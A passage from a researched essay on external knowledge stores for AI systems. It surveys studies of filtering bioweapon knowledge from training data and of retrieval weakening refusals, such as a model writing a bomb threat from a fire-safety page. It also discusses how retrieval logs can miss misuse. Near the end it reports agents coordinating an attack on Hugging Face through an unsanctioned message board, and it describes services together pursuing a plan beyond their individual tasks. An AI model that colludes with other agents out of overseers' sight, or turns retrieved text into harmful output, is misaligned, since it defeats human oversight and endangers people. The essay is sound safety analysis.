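Software could allow for this if each store recorded where its text came from. Grokipedia mostly doesn't. Although many of its articles are adapted from Wikipedia, only about one in 100,000 of its citations pointed to Wikipedia or another Wikimedia site. An AI system that looked for agreement between independent sources, as Drexler recommends, should count the two encyclopaedias as one source on the Indian power station but as two on the British prime minister. It couldn't distinguish these cases using the citations alone.

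## Does outside knowledge make AI systems safer?

An accurate store can still be dangerous, because a correct recipe for a nerve agent does more harm than a wrong one. If dangerous knowledge were in a store instead of in a model's weights, people could control who reads it and record who did. Experiments show that developers can keep much of this knowledge out of the weights of fairly small models, but those models can still use it when someone supplies it. Other experiments show that even harmless documents can make a model more likely to give harmful answers.

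### Training a model without dangerous knowledge

Developers usually train a model on nearly everything and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone who can download the model can undo the refusals with a little fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed biology related to biological weapons from the training data, and tested the models on fairly harmless questions about it.

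The filter had two stages. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and software searched the training data for them. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search flagged.

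The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. On the dangerous subject, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but these are easier to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right on the original version of the test.

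The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined group could go further. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power.

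Filtering may work even better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They compared hiding individual medical words and phrases with removing whole documents. When words and phrases were hidden, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a 30th of the computation. Both effects grew with model size, though all of these models were far smaller than the leading ones.

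Developers can also train a model to be bad at a subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with regular training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore performance as with filtering alone.

### An open store undoes the filter

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. When the researchers put the abstract in the context, the filtered models answered well. The filter had limited what the models could recall, but they could still use information supplied in the context.

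The effect of a filter therefore depends on what the model can look up:

| | Anyone can read the dangerous entries | Only approved users can read them |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary model** | Can recall the knowledge or look it up | Can still recall it for anyone who gets past its refusals |
| **Filtered model** | Can look it up | Can look it up only for approved users |

Only the last combination gives much protection, and it relies mainly on controlling access to the store. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let its model read a restricted database when working for trusted users. For example, the model could read entries on dangerous viruses when working for a vaccine laboratory, but not when helping a stranger. Biomedical research already has similar arrangements. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give only trusted users access to their data and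 require them to keep it secure.

The safest place to enforce such a rule is in the search, before the entry reaches the model. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that models working with a knowledge base can reveal content the user isn't allowed to see. Their method changes the model's internal vectors to steer its answer towards permitted material. This could be a useful second safeguard if the search returned a restricted entry by mistake.

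Operators could control trained memories in a similar way. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes AdapterSwap, which stores knowledge of each subject in its own small set of weights and limits which sets the software may load.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if dangerous information is easy to find, a person could search for it without a language model. This is a good point about information in a single abstract, but it is less convincing for Drexler's Large Knowledge Models, which are supposed to combine information scattered across many fields.

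Drexler's plan also makes restrictions harder to enforce, because he wants AI systems to gather all public information into many competing stores. Suppose ten operators each have an independent 90% chance of blocking a dangerous entry. An attacker needs only one operator to fail, and the chance that all ten block the entry is about 35% (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

A filtered model may also be less useful to people allowed to read the restricted entries. Finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than using it to design a vaccine. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could repeat medical words from a question but almost always used them wrongly. A larger model might learn enough from the entries to do better, but neither experiment tested expert work with a restricted store.

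### Harmless documents and harmful answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether a model that answers from a carefully chosen store is safer than one that answers from memory, using 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions. For each question, software found five paragraphs of Wikipedia, and the prompt told the model to use only those. A second language model judged whether each answer was safe.

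Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly by giving more unsafe answers. The rate for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Few of the retrieved documents were to blame, since only 5.3% of the sets contained harmful material. These are the rates of unsafe answers for some of the models when all five paragraphs were harmless:

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents |
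|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% |

Harmful documents were more dangerous individually, with Llama-3-8B giving unsafe answers to 31.5% of the questions that retrieved them. But they were so rare that harmless documents still accounted for most of its unsafe answers:

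(0.947 × 7.9%) / (0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5%) ≈ 82%

Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, but it was also bad at using documents and refused 22% of ordinary questions in a separate test.

An and colleagues found two causes when they read samples of the answers. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on escaping the police. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own weights, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that summarising documents is too different from the situations in which developers train models to refuse.

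Later experiments have mostly found that retrieval can weaken safeguards, but their results differ on how often harmless documents do so. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five small models the ability to search. The models refused 95–98% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval, 68–86% with Wikipedia and 55–89% with one of the web search systems. Adding safety instructions to the Wikipedia system raised the refusal rate for four models but lowered it for GPT-4o mini.

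In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes more carefully by asking five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with related articles that didn't, and with unrelated articles. All five gave unsafe answers most often when they had the article with the answer, so even an ordinary encyclopaedia can make a model less safe. The share of questions they answered correctly, which was measured separately from safety, rose from 6–26% without documents to 41–91% with that article.

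Related articles without the answer clearly increased unsafe answers only for Qwen-2.5-7B. Unrelated articles produced the safest behaviour, so a long context alone wasn't the problem. The two studies' results may differ partly because of the documents they used. Indira Saravanan and Fraser checked that the related articles didn't contain the answer, whereas An and colleagues' harmless paragraphs could still include information a model could misuse.

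The effect was larger when a user gave the model a particular web page and asked it to do something harmful "based on the content". *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested eight open models this way, and the share of harmful outputs rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. Even pages that warned against the harmful behaviour raised the average harm score from 1.80 to 2.25 on a scale of 1 to 5. Pages on other subjects had no such effect.

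The average harm score also depended on when the model fetched the page. It was 2.66 when the model did so in response to the harmful request and 2.44 when it did so before the request arrived. An AI service could therefore reduce the risk slightly by fetching pages before requests arrive.

Nawal and colleagues found much smaller effects in some commercial models. Warning pages raised the harm score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.4 to 0.6 for two Gemini models. All of these models are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently. Developers should still test a model with its store attached, since a model that scores well without the store may score badly with it.

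Agents that save their own notes need the same tests. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports cases in which an agent's record of earlier, harmless tasks changed its response from safe to unsafe. For example, instructions for lighting something may be safe in one setting but dangerous in a home.

Filtering could help here, because a model can't add dangerous details that its weights don't contain. None of these retrieval experiments compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so we don't know how much it would help.

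### What retrieval logs would miss

Software that searches a store can easily record who asked for which entry. With these records, Drexler's 2019 idea of watching which outside resources a system calls could be used to detect misuse. None of the retrieval experiments above tested this use of logs, but Nawal and colleagues' results show some of its limits.

In one test, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it was given no web page. When it was given a page about evacuating buildings and reporting emergencies, it wrote a detailed threat. A log of the pages it read would contain only advice on fire safety. The harmful details in such answers often came from the model rather than the page.

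A safety classifier that saw only the pages flagged 25% of them. When it saw the request and the page together, it flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral request for a summary, it flagged only 35.0%. A useful log should therefore include the user's request as well as the entries, but someone who hides their purpose could still avoid detection.

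Some harmful requests would leave no record of a lookup. When the models could choose whether to retrieve anything, five of the 11 did so for fewer than 27% of the harmful requests. For the other requests, the log would be empty whether the model refused or answered from its weights. This gap would be hard to close, because even the small models trained to rely on a store still recalled many facts when it was switched off.

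False alarms are another problem, because most people who read about dangerous subjects have good reasons. If a store had a million users and ten of them planned to do harm, an alarm might catch nine of the ten but also flag one in 1,000 of the others, or about 1,000 people. Fewer than 1% of its alerts would then be correct. Logs could help investigators who already had other evidence, but logs alone would be a poor reason to accuse anyone.

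### Stores and agents

A shared store would suit the services Drexler proposes, because they could build on the same knowledge without a single agent to coordinate them. One service could read the results of drug trials, suggest a new drug and stop. Another could later test the suggestion. Neither would have to remember the project or plan its next stage.

However, McCluskey warns that the same store would probably speed up learning in any agents. He also suspects, in *QNR prospects*, that a rich store would still need some general-purpose system on top of it, though this system might be simpler and easier to build than the store. If so, the store would make it easier for anyone to build a powerful agent.

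A group of limited services could also behave like an agent if they all followed the same plan. Suppose a planning service writes a company's strategy into the store, a purchasing service carries out part of it, and a third service records the results for the planner to read next week. Each service stops after its task, but the plan stays in the store and the group can pursue it for months. By contrast, two rival companies' services that keep undercutting each other's prices aren't acting as one agent, because they may reach an outcome that neither company wants.

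AI systems can also use a store they can write to as a way to communicate with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Limiting who can write to a store helps against planted documents and would also reduce this risk.
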